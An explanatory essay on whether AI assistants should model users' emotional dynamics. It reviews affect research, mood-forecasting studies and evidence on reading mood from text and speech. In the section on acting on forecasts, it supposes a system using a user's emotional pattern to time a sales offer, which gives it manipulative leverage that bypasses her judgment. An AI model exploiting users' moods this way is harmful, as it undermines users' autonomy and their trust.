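# Should AI systems be allowed to model a user's emotional dynamics over time?

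## What it means to model a person's emotions over time

Modeling a person's emotional dynamics means estimating how their feelings rise, fall and respond to events over hours, days or months, and storing the estimate in a usable form. Psychologists have done this for decades with volunteers who rate their own feelings several times a day. A long-memory assistant (a chatbot that keeps or can search a user's past conversations and uses them in new ones) can now gather months of remarks about bad nights, difficult colleagues and good news without a questionnaire. Whether a company should be allowed to turn those remarks into a model of the user's moods depends partly on what the model would contain, and most of the terms for describing that come from psychology.

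### Affect, and how researchers record it

Affect, or "mood" in everyday language, is how a person feels at a given moment. It varies on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. In *Feelings Change*, Kuppens, Oravecz and Tuerlinckx (2010) hold that a person always has some position on both scales, so a researcher can ask for a rating at any time.

Ordinary feeling words fit on this grid. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026), an entry in a contest to predict people's self-rated affect from their own short texts, uses five levels of valence and three of arousal. "Content, calm" has the highest valence and the lowest arousal. "Lively, enthusiastic" has the same valence but the highest arousal. "Jittery, nervous" also has the highest arousal but is at the unpleasant end of the valence scale. The two scales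 are largely separate in practice too. Valence and arousal correlated at only 0.24 to 0.28 in *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset of daily-life ratings collected alongside phone and wearable data. Detecting high arousal is therefore not enough to determine whether a user is frightened or delighted.

The usual way to collect ratings is experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment. A phone or handheld computer prompts people several times a day, wherever they are, to report how they feel right then. Kuppens and colleagues gave 79 Belgian students a palmtop that beeped ten times a day for 14 days, once at a random moment in each tenth of the student's waking hours. At each beep, students marked a point on a 99-by-99 grid of valence and arousal. They answered 82% of the beeps. In *What happens at night?*, Lücke, Scott and colleagues (2025) studied 254 adults in the Bronx, who answered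 five beeps a day for up to three 14-day periods. They rated feelings such as "angry" and "joyful" on sliders from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score for negative affect and another for positive affect.

Most such studies are short. *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research* summarises Wrzus and Neubauer's review of 477 articles, which found that the typical design was six prompts a day for seven days. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data* reports that studies of children and teenagers had a median length of ten days and a maximum of 274. Research on how moods change therefore rests mainly on a week or two of data per person, collected through prompts spread across the day. An assistant may have a year of messages from a user, but only from times when the user chose to write.

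### The parts of a trajectory

The sequence of one person's affect over hours, days or months is an affect trajectory. Kuppens and colleagues describe it with an account they call DynAffect, which has three parts. Each person has a home base, the combination of valence and arousal around which their feelings move. Events, hormones, weather, music and much else push affect away from the home base, and people differ in how far they get pushed; this is their variability. Then there is a pull back towards the home base, which the account attributes to the ways people regulate their feelings, deliberately or not. For a single scale the rule is short:

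change in affect per unit of time = strength of pull × (home base − current affect) + random shocks

In the first equation, the further a person is from their emotional baseline, the faster they tend to return to it. The second equation treats any rating as the true feeling plus some measurement error. Every quantity in these equations can differ from person to person. In the technical sense, a model of a user's emotional dynamics is, at its simplest, a set of these numbers for that user.

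Kuppens and colleagues tested whether affect is pulled back toward a home base by fitting five simpler models to the same ratings. In the 14-day study, the two that fit worst were a model with no pull, in which affect wanders without tending to return, and a model with an infinitely strong pull, in which each rating is unrelated to the one before. So moods depend partly on earlier moods, but they do not drift indefinitely. The home base itself can shift after major life events.

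Ruth, a hypothetical user, rates herself from 0 to 10 on each scale five times a day for two days.

| When | What had just happened | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Nothing much | 6 | 4 |
| Monday 12:30 | Lunch with a colleague | 7 | 5 |
| Monday 15:00 | A harsh email from her manager | 3 | 8 |
| Monday 17:30 | The journey home | 4 | 6 |
| Monday 20:00 | Television | 5 | 3 |
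| Tuesday 10:00 | Nothing much | 6 | 3 |
| Tuesday 12:30 | Work going well | 7 | 4 |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Her sister rings with good news | 9 | 7 |
| Tuesday 17:30 | The journey home | 7 | 4 |
| Tuesday 20:00 | A book | 6 | 2 |

Her valence averages 6.0, a first estimate of her home base, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 1.6. Both figures are fairly ordinary. On the same 0-to-10 scale, Lücke and colleagues' participants averaged 6.1 for positive affect, with a typical spread of 1.5 around their own averages. Her valence returns toward home base after the email, rising from 3 to 4, 5, and then 6 by morning, and again after the phone call, falling from 9 to 7 to 6. Both events raised her arousal, but the email lowered her valence and the call raised it.

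Emotional inertia is the degree to which a person's affect at one moment carries over to the next. The weaker the pull, the higher the inertia. Researchers estimate it by checking how well each rating predicts the next, on a scale where 0 means no carry-over and 1 means that the whole deviation persists. Ruth's inertia for valence is about 0.4. Unlike variability, inertia depends on the order of the ratings. If she had given the same ten ratings in the order 9, 3, 7, 4, 7, 5, 7, 6, 6, 6, her average and spread would be the same, but her inertia would be about −0.7, which means that her ratings would tend to alternate between above and below her average.

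Lücke and colleagues put average inertia at 0.28 for negative affect and 0.36 for positive affect, across gaps of about 2.6 hours within a day. Someone three points below their usual positive affect for that day would, on average, still be about one point below it at the next rating. At that rate, a deviation halves in an hour and three-quarters. Less than a hundredth would remain after a night of nearly 14 hours, but Lücke and colleagues found that about 0.19 of the evening's feeling carried into the morning, so something different happens during sleep. These are averages over many people. A simulation they cite suggests that it would take about 100 days of ratings to establish whether one person's overnight carry-over differs from their daytime carry-over. Ruth's two days fall far short of that, though an assistant with long memory could at least cover the time span.

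The remaining piece is reactivity, meaning how strongly a person's feelings change in response to events. Daily-life ratings are poor at isolating it because people experience different events. If Ruth has many low afternoons, she may be unusually sensitive to criticism, or she may have an unusually unpleasant manager. Koval, Sütterlin and Kuppens (2016), in *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being*, avoided this problem by showing two groups of students (100 and 202 people) ten film clips in a fixed order and asking them to rate their feelings after each clip and each rest. Since everyone saw the same films, differences in how their feelings changed had to come from the viewers. An assistant can't give its users the same experiences and has to rely on their own accounts of what happened, so a stored note that Ruth "reacts badly to criticism" could reflect how her manager behaves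 rather than how sensitive she is.

### Differences between people and changes within one

Some people are consistently more cheerful than others, which is called between-person variation. Each person also has better and worse days, and these ups and downs around their own average are called within-person variation. In Lücke and colleagues' data, each accounts for roughly half of the total variation.

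That split allows a system to look better than it is. If a program knew only each participant's average and guessed it at every beep, its guesses would correlate with the real ratings at about 0.7, even though it couldn't distinguish a person's good days from their bad ones. *Exploring Daily Emotional Well-Being through Personalized Data Analysis* (2026), a small study with 220 rated days, reports a similar result. Guessing the whole group's average happiness every time gave a mean error of 0.71 points, and a model that used daily behaviour and circumstances did about as well. Guessing each participant's own average reduced the error to 0.53. This last method is called the person-mean baseline, and a more sophisticated model has to beat it before anyone can credit the model with following a person's moods.

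A system can be good at identifying generally unhappy users without being good at tracking one user's changes in mood, partly because the two abilities draw on different evidence. Vocabulary, interests and hours of use may identify a generally unhappy user quite well but barely change between that user's good and bad days. The same cue can even have opposite meanings for the two tasks. For example, it may be that people who write long messages are gloomier on average, but that each of them writes longer messages when cheerful.

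Psychologists have themselves confused differences between people with changes within one person. In *The measurement of within-person affect variation*, Brose, Schmiedek and colleagues (2020) reviewed 59 studies of people's changing feelings and found that 22 had taken their questions from questionnaires designed to tell people apart. A set of questions can correctly rank three people by their usual negative affect and still be unreliable at ranking one person's negative affect on three occasions. Only seven of the 50 articles that reported those studies gave the kind of reliability figures for within-person change that the methods literature recommends. The organisers of the contest that Hryhoryeva and colleagues entered avoid the confusion, at least for reading affect from a text, by scoring performance between users and within users separately. An auditor given a single accuracy figure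 by a vendor needs the same breakdown.

A system that can only distinguish generally cheerful users from gloomy ones could still do harm by helping someone choose whom to target, but it would be of little use for choosing when.

### From reading a message to acting on a forecast

With material like Ruth's, a system might do five things, each of which goes further into her emotional life than the one before.

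An AI system might estimate a user's mood from her current message. "My manager has just torn my report apart" suggests low valence and high arousal, and the system can discard that estimate when the conversation ends. Or it might store an emotional fact, such as a note that an email from her manager upset her on Monday. That note still records only a single event that she reported herself.

An emotional profile stores not just events but also Ruth's typical moods, triggers and reactions, as notes or numbers. It might record that she is usually fairly content, gets upset by criticism and recovers overnight. A profile can reveal things that Ruth never said. Among Kuppens and colleagues' students, those with a less pleasant home base and more variable valence tended to score higher on neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and distress, although the correlations were modest (0.39 and 0.28 in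 size). Inferences about mental health are less reliable. Koval and colleagues linked higher inertia of negative emotions to depressive symptoms, but Lücke and colleagues found no such link. Even a weak inference can do harm if it is stored and someone treats it as a finding.

Forecasting uses the information the system has stored to estimate how Ruth will feel later, such as predicting that she will feel low on the afternoon of her next performance review. Reading and forecasting are separate skills, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

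Finally, the system might act on the result. It could soften its tone, suggest a walk before the review, or pick that afternoon to offer her a subscription. At this step, knowing a user's emotional state or pattern can give the system manipulative leverage, which is extra power to change what the user does in ways that bypass their judgment.

Working systems already combine these steps. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes PAIR, a companion that 19 people used for 14 days, over 1,093 sessions. When a user describes an event, PAIR estimates their valence, arousal and sense of control. It stores recurring concerns, the user's corrections and the outcomes of earlier advice from one session to the next. It chooses a strategy based on how intense the feeling is, how controllable the situation is and when the event takes place.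 It also predicts how the user will feel after the guidance it proposes, but it doesn't forecast further ahead, such as to the following week.

The steps are ordered by intrusiveness, but a system can skip some of them. A chatbot that replies gently to an upset message goes straight from reading to acting and stores nothing. An assistant that can search old conversations could assemble something very like a profile when it answers, even if no profile is stored.

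"Allowed", too, has more than one meaning, because permission can come from the law, a company or the user. A company may set rules for its own product or for other firms that build on its model, and a user may agree or refuse through a setting or by saying so. One permission does not replace another. A company can ban a lawful practice, and a user's consent does not by itself lift a statutory prohibition. Each permission can also stop at a different step. Ruth might be glad for an assistant to notice that she is upset, and content for it to remember the email, but not want it to keep a standing description of her weak points. Her assistant's maker might build that profile to improve its replies but forbid any use of it in selling. A legislature might permit all of this and prohibit only certain ways of acting on the result.

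## Testing the claim that a person's moods can be predicted

A system that could forecast Ruth's moods could use the forecasts to offer help before a bad afternoon or to sell her something during one. Published results on mood prediction look much better or worse depending on what researchers compare the forecasts with.

### Scoring a forecast against the person's own average

*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) reviewed studies that used phones and wearable sensors to estimate moods and stress. Only about 23% of them reported a person-mean baseline, which always guesses each person's average. The omission matters because, for some mood measures, this baseline explains more than 80% of the variation in a group.

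DeMasi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on two public data sets. In one, 15 American students rated their stress daily over a semester. In the other, 31 people connected with another university rated their happiness and stress. The researchers used phone location records to estimate whether each person was stressed or happy on a given day. Models built for each person did much better than guessing the whole group's most common answer, but no better than guessing that person's own most common answer. For the students' stress, the model was wrong on 29.1% of days and the personal guess on 29.2%. In the other group, the model's error rate was higher than the guess's for happiness (18.7% against 16.5%) and lower for stress (23.4% against 25.2%), though the improvement for stress was not statistically significant. The researchers tested each day with a model trained on all the other days,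 including later ones, which a real forecaster would not have.

Their remedy is "user lift", the baseline's error minus the model's error, calculated separately for each user. The average shows whether the model predicts better than the baseline overall, and the spread shows how many users it predicts no better for.

Many studies instead report R², the share of variation that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the group's average)

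A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the group's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Because the formula compares the model with the group's average, a program that stores only each user's average can score 0.4 or 0.5. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (2026) reports that group-level models of daily ratings scored from 0.14 for feeling sad to 0.38 for feeling happy. An auditor can't tell from such scores alone whether a model follows anyone's good and bad days, but can find out by recalculating them with each person's own average in the denominator.

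### How much one mood reveals about the next

The simplest model that does follow changes uses only the person's average and their latest rating. Statisticians call it a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1):

x(t) = m + φ(x(t−1) − m) + error

Here x(t) is the rating at one prompt, x(t−1) is the rating at the previous prompt, m is the person's average and φ (phi) is their emotional inertia. When prompts are evenly spaced, this rule is equivalent to the pull towards a home base in DynAffect.

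In this example, Ruth's average rating is 6 and φ is 0.3, which is close to the averages that Lücke and colleagues measured. On Monday she rates herself 7 at lunch, so the model forecasts 6.3 for three o'clock. Then the email arrives and she reports 3. From that rating the model forecasts 5.1 for half past five, and she reports 4. The person-mean baseline would have forecast 6 both times, so the AR(1) model was slightly further off on the drop but closer on the recovery. It can forecast how a mood fades, but it contains no information about what will start the next one.

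To work out the gain across a whole group, suppose that 40% of the variation in ratings lies between people and 60% within them, and that everyone's φ is 0.3. Each person's average then explains 40% of the total variation. The previous rating explains φ squared, or 9%, of the other 60%, which is about 5% of the total (0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054). That raises R² from 0.40 to about 0.45 and makes the typical error less than 5% smaller.

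Even this small gain disappears quickly. With five prompts a day, the same time tomorrow is five steps away, so the carry-over is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.002. If Ruth is three points below her average at three o'clock on Monday, the model predicts she will be less than a hundredth of a point below it at three o'clock on Tuesday. If her home base stays the same, the best forecast for tomorrow is that she will feel as she usually does. Forecasting her mood a day ahead more accurately than that would require another source of information.

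### Adding phones and smartwatches

Sensors are one possible way to predict moods. Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, studied 242 patients in Berlin who were about to start therapy for conditions such as depression, anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Eight times a day for 14 days, a phone app asked them to rate eight negative feelings from 1 to 7, while the phone and a smartwatch recorded heart rate, steps, activity and location. This gave 19,792 ratings, each paired with sensor data from the preceding two hours. The researchers trained their models on the first 80% of each patient's ratings and tested them on the last 20%. They also kept 24 patients out of the training entirely, to test the models on new patients.

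Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, followed 133 adults around St. Louis for 14 days. Participants reported their feelings five times a day while their phones logged location, calls and screen use. The main model was a transformer, a type of neural network, adapted for data collected over time. It received the phone data and each person's past ratings, average and spread. The test used each person's last four reports, about a day's worth.

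The table gives R² in both studies for the best models that used sensor data but no ratings from the person, for the person's average alone, and for models that combined sensor data with that average.

| Test | Sensors only | Person's average only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammelrath and colleagues, negative affect, known patients | 0.012 | 0.512 | 0.520 |
| Hammelrath and colleagues, negative affect, new patients | 0.004 | 0.287 | 0.293 |
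| Zhu and colleagues, negative affect | 0.046 | 0.402 | 0.452 |
| Zhu and colleagues, positive affect | 0.108 | 0.361 | 0.325 |

For the Berlin patients, adding sensor data to the person's average rating reduced the typical error from 0.600 to 0.596 on a seven-point scale. When the system had none of a new patient's ratings, as it would with a new user, its estimates were about as good as giving everyone the same number. After adjustment to the first 80% of the new patients' ratings, the best model had an error of 0.293, slightly worse than the 0.287 from using each patient's average over the same period.

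Zhu and colleagues found an improvement for negative affect. The share of variation explained rose from 40.2% to 45.2%, and the typical error fell from 0.66 to 0.62 points. Some of that gain may be luck, because they ran the transformer with six time windows and two ways of labelling places, then reported whichever version did best on the test data, which tends to overstate performance. They found no significant gain for positive affect. This suggests that a vendor can't show that its system tracks enjoyment just by showing that it tracks distress.

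A network that used only people's past ratings predicted negative affect no better than their averages did, and it improved on those averages by a negligible 0.002 points for positive affect. This fits the arithmetic above. A φ of 0.3 adds only about 1.5 points to R² averaged over the next four prompts, which is hard to detect in 532 test ratings.

Both studies also gave their models an easier task than forecasting, because the sensor data ran up to the moment of each rating. The models were partly estimating current mood, yet they still improved little on the person's average. Neither study used anything people wrote or said. But if the person's average is most of what a system can learn from weeks of data, a company that stores only that average already holds most of the predictive value, even though the average might seem too simple to count as an emotional profile.

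### Why 87% accuracy can mean little

Some systems forecast an event, such as a user feeling lonely this evening. Their makers often report accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, but this is misleading when the event is rare. If Ruth feels lonely one evening in ten, a program that always forecasts "not lonely" is 90% accurate, even though it never predicts her loneliness.

Modern language models can fail in this way. In *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language* (2026), a language model forecast the severity of people's symptoms from phone data. Without examples to learn from, it answered "normal" every time and was right 55% of the time. A version that received recent examples was right only 52% of the time, but it was the better system because it identified some of the mild, moderate and severe cases. Its macro-F1, a score that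 gives each category equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.39, compared with 0.18 for the version without examples.

The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids this problem. If a model gives every occasion a risk score, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lonely occasion scores higher than a randomly chosen occasion that wasn't lonely. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, however rare loneliness is.

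*Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences* (Beck and Jackson, 2022) built a separate model for each of 104 students, who had completed an average of 57 surveys, mostly over two weeks. Each model used the student's answers about their feelings, behaviour and situation to forecast whether they would report loneliness, procrastination or studying at the next survey, roughly four hours later. The results look quite different when measured by accuracy and by AUC. For loneliness, average accuracy was 0.87, while average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on the method.

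An AUC in the seventies is still better than chance, and because each model covered only one student, it can't come from telling lonely students apart from sociable ones. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can track changes in one person. But the loneliness models covered only about 51 students, because the researchers had to drop anyone whose answers hardly varied. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because they come from the best-performing models after the researchers had tried six sets of predictors, on test periods of around 14 surveys per student.

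Suppose a system with an AUC of 0.75 scores 100 occasions, ten of them lonely, and the risk scores for both kinds of occasion follow bell curves of equal width. If the system sets its alarm to catch five of the ten lonely occasions, the alarm will also go off on about 15 of the other 90, so three alarms in four would be false. That error rate would be acceptable for a friendly check-in, or for an advertiser for whom a badly timed offer costs nothing, but not for a system that restricted what a user could do or alerted their family.

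### Why complicated models often lose

Anxiety at noon may plausibly predict irritability at three o'clock. A vector autoregressive model, or VAR(1), allows for this by predicting each feeling from all the feelings at the previous prompt. With six feelings, a VAR(1) model has 36 carry-over numbers to estimate for each person, while an AR(1) model has six.

Bulteel and colleagues compared VAR and AR models in *VAR(1) based models do not always outpredict AR(1) models* (2018), using three psychological data sets that covered 175 people, with averages of 41 to 70 ratings per person. They fitted each model to part of the data and tested it on blocks they had left out. The VAR models predicted no better than the AR models. A model with many adjustable numbers and little data tends to overfit, which means it fits chance patterns from the particular week that don't recur.

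Bulteel and colleagues concluded that it isn't meaningful to analyse such data with a VAR model. Dablander, Ryan and Haslbeck (2020), in *Choosing between AR(1) and VAR(1) models in typical psychological applications*, replied that this was too sweeping. They simulated 7,400 different patterns of six interacting feelings, with 100 records for each pattern. The feelings did affect one another, so VAR was the right kind of model, but AR(1) got closer to the true numbers when records were short. VAR overtook it at a median length of 89 ratings, earlier where feelings affected each other strongly and later where they hardly did. At the lengths typical of psychology studies, which model did better for a given person depended largely on chance.

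The two sides agree on the main lesson, that a simple model can beat a more realistic one when data are scarce. Dablander and colleagues suggest that researchers with fewer than 60 ratings should keep the simpler model unless the complicated one is clearly better. Collecting 89 ratings at five prompts a day takes 18 days, even if the person answers every prompt. The typical study, with six prompts a day for a week, yields at most 42.

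Their simulations also showed that the model that forecasts better doesn't always have more accurate parameters. A system might forecast Ruth's ratings fairly well and still be wrong that her anxiety leads to irritability, so her emotional profile would list anxiety as a trigger when it isn't one.

With longer records, a more flexible model can predict moods slightly better than simple guesses do. *Computational network models for forecasting and control of mental health trajectories* (Fechtelpeter, Rauschenberg and colleagues, 2025) used three 40-day trials with 145 participants, who rated states such as stress and relaxation and received short exercises. Each day the researchers retrained their models and forecast the next day's ratings. A recurrent neural network, which can represent feelings that interact in uneven and changing ways, had average errors of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two test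 groups. Guessing the overall mean gave errors of 0.92 and 0.85, and repeating the last rating gave 0.87 and 0.86. VAR(1) did worse than either guess, at 0.98 and 0.89. The network's improvement over the overall mean was statistically significant in both groups, but its improvement over repeating the last rating was not significant in either. For all the models that tracked changes over time, errors grew as they forecast further ahead.

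### How well people forecast their own feelings

Users' own expectations, which they can share in conversation, are another source of information about their future moods. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 adults in Australia predicted each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100, and rated their feelings up to nine times a day. When someone forecast a day ten points more positive than usual for them, their ratings the next day were on average about 2.6 points more positive than usual. The corresponding increase for negative feelings was 2.5 points. The results were similar after adjusting for how people had felt on the day of the forecast, so they weren't simply projecting that day's mood onto the next.

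A person's evening forecast explains roughly 5% of the variation in their mood the next day, judging by how much the forecasts and ratings varied. That is a small share, but an AR(1) model with a fixed average explains almost none of the variation that far ahead. People presumably do better because they know what they have planned.

People predict their feelings even better when they have a particular event in mind. In a second study by Moeck and colleagues, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to each morning, predicted how it would make them feel, and reported in the evening how it had made them feel. Someone who expected to feel one point worse than usual about the event ended up feeling about half a point worse. Some of that agreement may come from people remembering their predictions. Still, the result suggests that an assistant would learn more about how Ruth will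 feel on Thursday from hearing that she has a performance review that day than from a month of her past moods.

People are worse at predicting the level of their feelings. In the first study, they overestimated the next day's negative affect by about 6 points compared with their momentary ratings, and the coming week's by 16. An assistant that treated a user's dread as an accurate forecast would therefore expect a worse week than the user was likely to have.

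### What keeps accuracy down

Part of the error comes from noise in the ratings. Zhu and colleagues estimated the reliability of changes within a person at 0.64 for negative affect and 0.69 for positive affect, so roughly a third of the variation in a person's scores is noise. Suppose again that 40% of the total variation lies between people. Even a perfect forecast of the underlying feeling would then reach an R² of only about 0.78 for negative affect (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.64). The best model reached 0.45, so noise explains some of the model's error but not most of it.

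Mood ratings also depend on when people are asked. Moeck and colleagues' participants rated their negative affect at an average of 24 out of 100 in the moment, 29 when looking back over the day and 32 when looking back over the week. An assistant that learns about feelings mainly afterwards may get a more negative record than one that asks at the time, and a forecast that is accurate for one kind of rating can be wrong for the other.

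Much of the remaining shortfall is probably due to events. Nothing in Ruth's earlier ratings could have revealed that her manager would send that email. Hammelrath and colleagues asked patients who they were with and what they were doing, but left the answers out of their models because they wanted to test sensors alone. Their results therefore don't show what a system could do with information about a person's plans, though some events will still surprise everyone, including the user.

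People also differ a great deal in how predictable they are. *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context* (2024) reports an average R² of 0.06 for models that used people's social contacts and surroundings. For the most predictable participants, the figure was 0.21 for positive affect and 0.30 for negative affect, while for others the forecasts were worse than the baseline. The most useful predictors also differ from person to person. Across the seven feelings and behaviours that Beck and Jackson tried to forecast, no single predictor ranked among the top five for more than 40% of the students. Fechtelpeter and colleagues used their network to rank eight exercises by how much each should help a given person. The ranking matched the actual results closely for 31% of participants and moderately for 23%, but not meaningfully for about a third. A product's average accuracy would hide these differences,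 and a regulator worried about exploitation would want to know how well it predicts the moods of its most predictable users.

The participants may not be typical of an assistant's users either. Hammelrath and colleagues began with 403 patients and excluded 161, mostly for answering too few prompts. Those excluded were less likely to be fit for work, which may mean they were more unwell.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies shows whether a model's forecasts hold up weeks or months after training. Zhu and colleagues tested their models only on the day or so after training ended, and say it is unclear whether the forecasts would last that long. Beck and Jackson give a similar warning. The 40-day trials ran longer, but the researchers retrained their models daily and forecast only the next day. DeMasi and colleagues had students' stress ratings for a whole semester,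 but they tested their models by withholding one day at a time, which doesn't show whether a model fitted in September still works in December.

A longer record could make forecasts worse or better, depending on how it is used. DeMasi and colleagues note that a person's baseline may change over an extended period, in which case an average from last winter could mislead. But Hryhoryeva and colleagues point to evidence that well-being varies mostly over weeks or longer rather than from day to day. If so, a two-week study misses most of the variation, and slow changes are easier to forecast than fast ones. A system might fail to predict how Ruth will feel on Tuesday afternoon but correctly detect that she is having a bad month. Slow changes are also the ones that matter for noticing a relapse into depression.

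A claim about forecasting over months therefore needs a tougher baseline than a fixed average. The obvious choice is the person's average over the past week or two, which changes as their mood does. Asselbergs and colleagues partly did this in *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (2016), comparing phone-based forecasts with each person's mean and with a model that used their ratings from the last two days. According to DeMasi and colleagues, the phone data did no better than a simple guess from past moods.

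A company that holds a year of someone's conversations has data over a longer period than these studies covered. But to test its forecasts, it would also need regular mood ratings from that person, which chat records don't normally contain.

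## Working out what conversations reveal about mood

Chat records contain the user's own words. Researchers have found that people's words in diaries and voice notes are much better for identifying their current mood than for forecasting later moods.

### Essays and feeling words from service workers

SemEval-2026 Task 2, the contest that Hryhoryeva and colleagues entered, provides the most direct comparison. SemEval is a series of language-processing contests. For this one, US service-industry workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" with either a short essay or a list of feeling words, and marked their own valence and arousal on a grid. One worker wrote about feeling content and calm while doing schoolwork and chose the highest valence. About seven hours later, the same worker reported feeling dizzy and chose the lowest.

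This is a harder and more relevant test than most because it uses the workers' own ratings. Hryhoryeva and colleagues point out that most research on emotion in text uses social media posts or reviews labelled by other people. Those labels show how a text comes across rather than how its writer felt.

The data contain 4,501 texts, and 2,764 of them, written by 137 workers, were available for training. Half of those workers contributed 14 texts or fewer, while one contributed 206. The texts span several years, but 92% of the workers took part in only one two-week period, so the contest provides little evidence about following one person for months.

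For mood reading, the organisers calculated separate correlations between users and within users. The composite score is the average of the two, taken after a transformation that makes correlations suitable for averaging.

### How well words show a current mood

*From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting* (Noor, Latif and colleagues, 2026) used the contest's data to compare reading mood from text with forecasting it. The best system for reading valence combined the current text, a set of numbers learned for each known user, and the user's recent ratings. Its composite correlations were 0.67 for valence and 0.45 for arousal. Most of this performance came from the text, since versions that used only the text scored 0.63 to 0.66 for valence and 0.38 to 0.44 for arousal.

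| What the estimate used | Valence, between users | Valence, within users | Arousal, between users | Arousal, within users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last three ratings | 0.84 | −0.09 | 0.79 | −0.08 |
| Current text | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Text and user identity | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Text, user identity and recent ratings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Past ratings were better than the current text at separating cheerful workers from gloomy ones, but only the current text could tell one worker's good moments from their bad ones. Its within-user correlation of 0.58 for valence means that it accounted for about a third of the within-user variation in valence, compared with about a sixth for arousal.

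The version without recent ratings could also estimate valence for workers who had not appeared in the training data, reaching 0.68 between users and 0.60 within users. A company could therefore train a system on paid volunteers and apply it to customers who have never rated their mood. It could also estimate each customer's usual mood by averaging the system's readings of many messages. A person's average mood accounts for most of the value in forecasting, so an assistant could acquire a rough version of the most useful part of an emotional profile without asking about feelings.

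Hryhoryeva and colleagues' system, built on OpenAI's large language model GPT-5, was the contest's overall winner for reading moods. It scored about the same as Noor and colleagues' much smaller model for valence (0.67) and clearly better for arousal (0.55). Most of the advantage in arousal came from workers whose earlier texts and ratings GPT-5 could use as examples.

Such examples can show how a particular person uses words. One worker twice wrote lists that began with "happy" but chose the middle of the valence scale both times. A model with that worker's history predicted the rating correctly, while one without it predicted the maximum. In tests on the development data, however, examples from the same user improved the readings only slightly more than well-chosen examples from other people.

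The errors were largest for strong feelings. Noor and colleagues' best valence system was off by an average of 0.29 points when arousal was moderate, but by 0.80 when it was high, on a scale from 0 to 2. It was also least accurate for negative moods. Its estimates tended to fall near the middle of the scale, so it would be more likely to miss a crisis than a mildly bad mood.

### Voice notes and work diaries

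A larger study, *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026), used speech. In it, 934 young adults in the United States described their situation, thoughts and feelings into their phones and rated their emotions at the same time. The researchers collected 12,285 recordings and tested their models on people whose recordings they had not used for training. The models' estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. Each figure combines differences between people with changes within them, so none of them shows how well the models tracked changes in one person's emotions.

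Most of the information about mood came from what people said. Models that used only the words did almost as well as models that used everything. Standard measures of pitch, loudness and rhythm reached only 0.15 for contentment and 0.11 for arousal, and could not produce a usable estimate of sadness. A neural network that worked directly on the audio did nearly as well as the models that used only words, but Koch and colleagues think this was probably because it picked up part of the meaning as well as the sound. Noise and differences between phones may also have hidden cues in the voice. On this evidence, a rule that restricted only the analysis of a user's tone of voice would not cover their words, which are the more informative source.

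An AI system could still infer mood from conversations if explicit emotion words were removed. When Koch and colleagues masked words such as "happy" and "angry", the correlations from their language model fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Other words carried some of the information. For example, people who talked about being tired or ill tended to report lower arousal, and those who used words such as "wish" and "hope" tended to be slightly less content.

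A newer model did better on a different task. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 days of voice diaries from 279 call-centre workers in South Korea. GPT-5.2 scored each day's transcript for 13 features, such as anger, time pressure and physical complaints. Background information, including a depression questionnaire and personality scores, explained 13.2% of the variation in daily stress ratings. Adding the GPT-5.2 scores raised this to 30.4%, while adding scores based on a dictionary of emotional and other words raised it to 16.9%. Workers also tended to report more stress on days when GPT-5.2 scored their diaries as more negative than usual for them.

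The diaries made this a favourable test for GPT-5.2. Twice a day, the app asked the workers to describe their stress aloud and then rate it, so the model was estimating stress from the workers' own descriptions of it. The dictionary was also at a disadvantage because it doesn't cover Korean, so Jeong and colleagues had to apply it to translations.

Only one of these studies followed the writers for as long as six months. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) trained a model on diary entries from 92 employees of a Japanese advertising company and tested it on 652 entries by 11 employees of an electronics manufacturer. The entries were about three lines long and didn't have to be about work. The employees also rated each day's happiness from 0 to 10. The researchers also tried a small Llama model,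 which they ran locally without giving it examples or training it on such diaries.

For nine of the 11 employees, the estimates correlated with the person's own ratings at 0.40 or more, the level Hayashi and colleagues had chosen as a sign of feasibility. The highest correlation, 0.81, came from the Llama model. These results are all within-person, and they show that estimating mood this way doesn't require a large company's best model. But with only 11 people, the proportion whose mood can be estimated this well could easily be quite different in another group, and for several employees the margin of error extended below 0.40.

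The estimates failed for some employees. One rated every day 8, yet the estimates still moved up and down. Another habitually called the day "nice" whatever the rating, and the correlation was slightly below zero. A third began with varied entries but later wrote much the same thing each day and repeatedly gave a rating of 0. An assistant that charted Ruth's mood could show her convincing rises and falls that came entirely from her choice of words.

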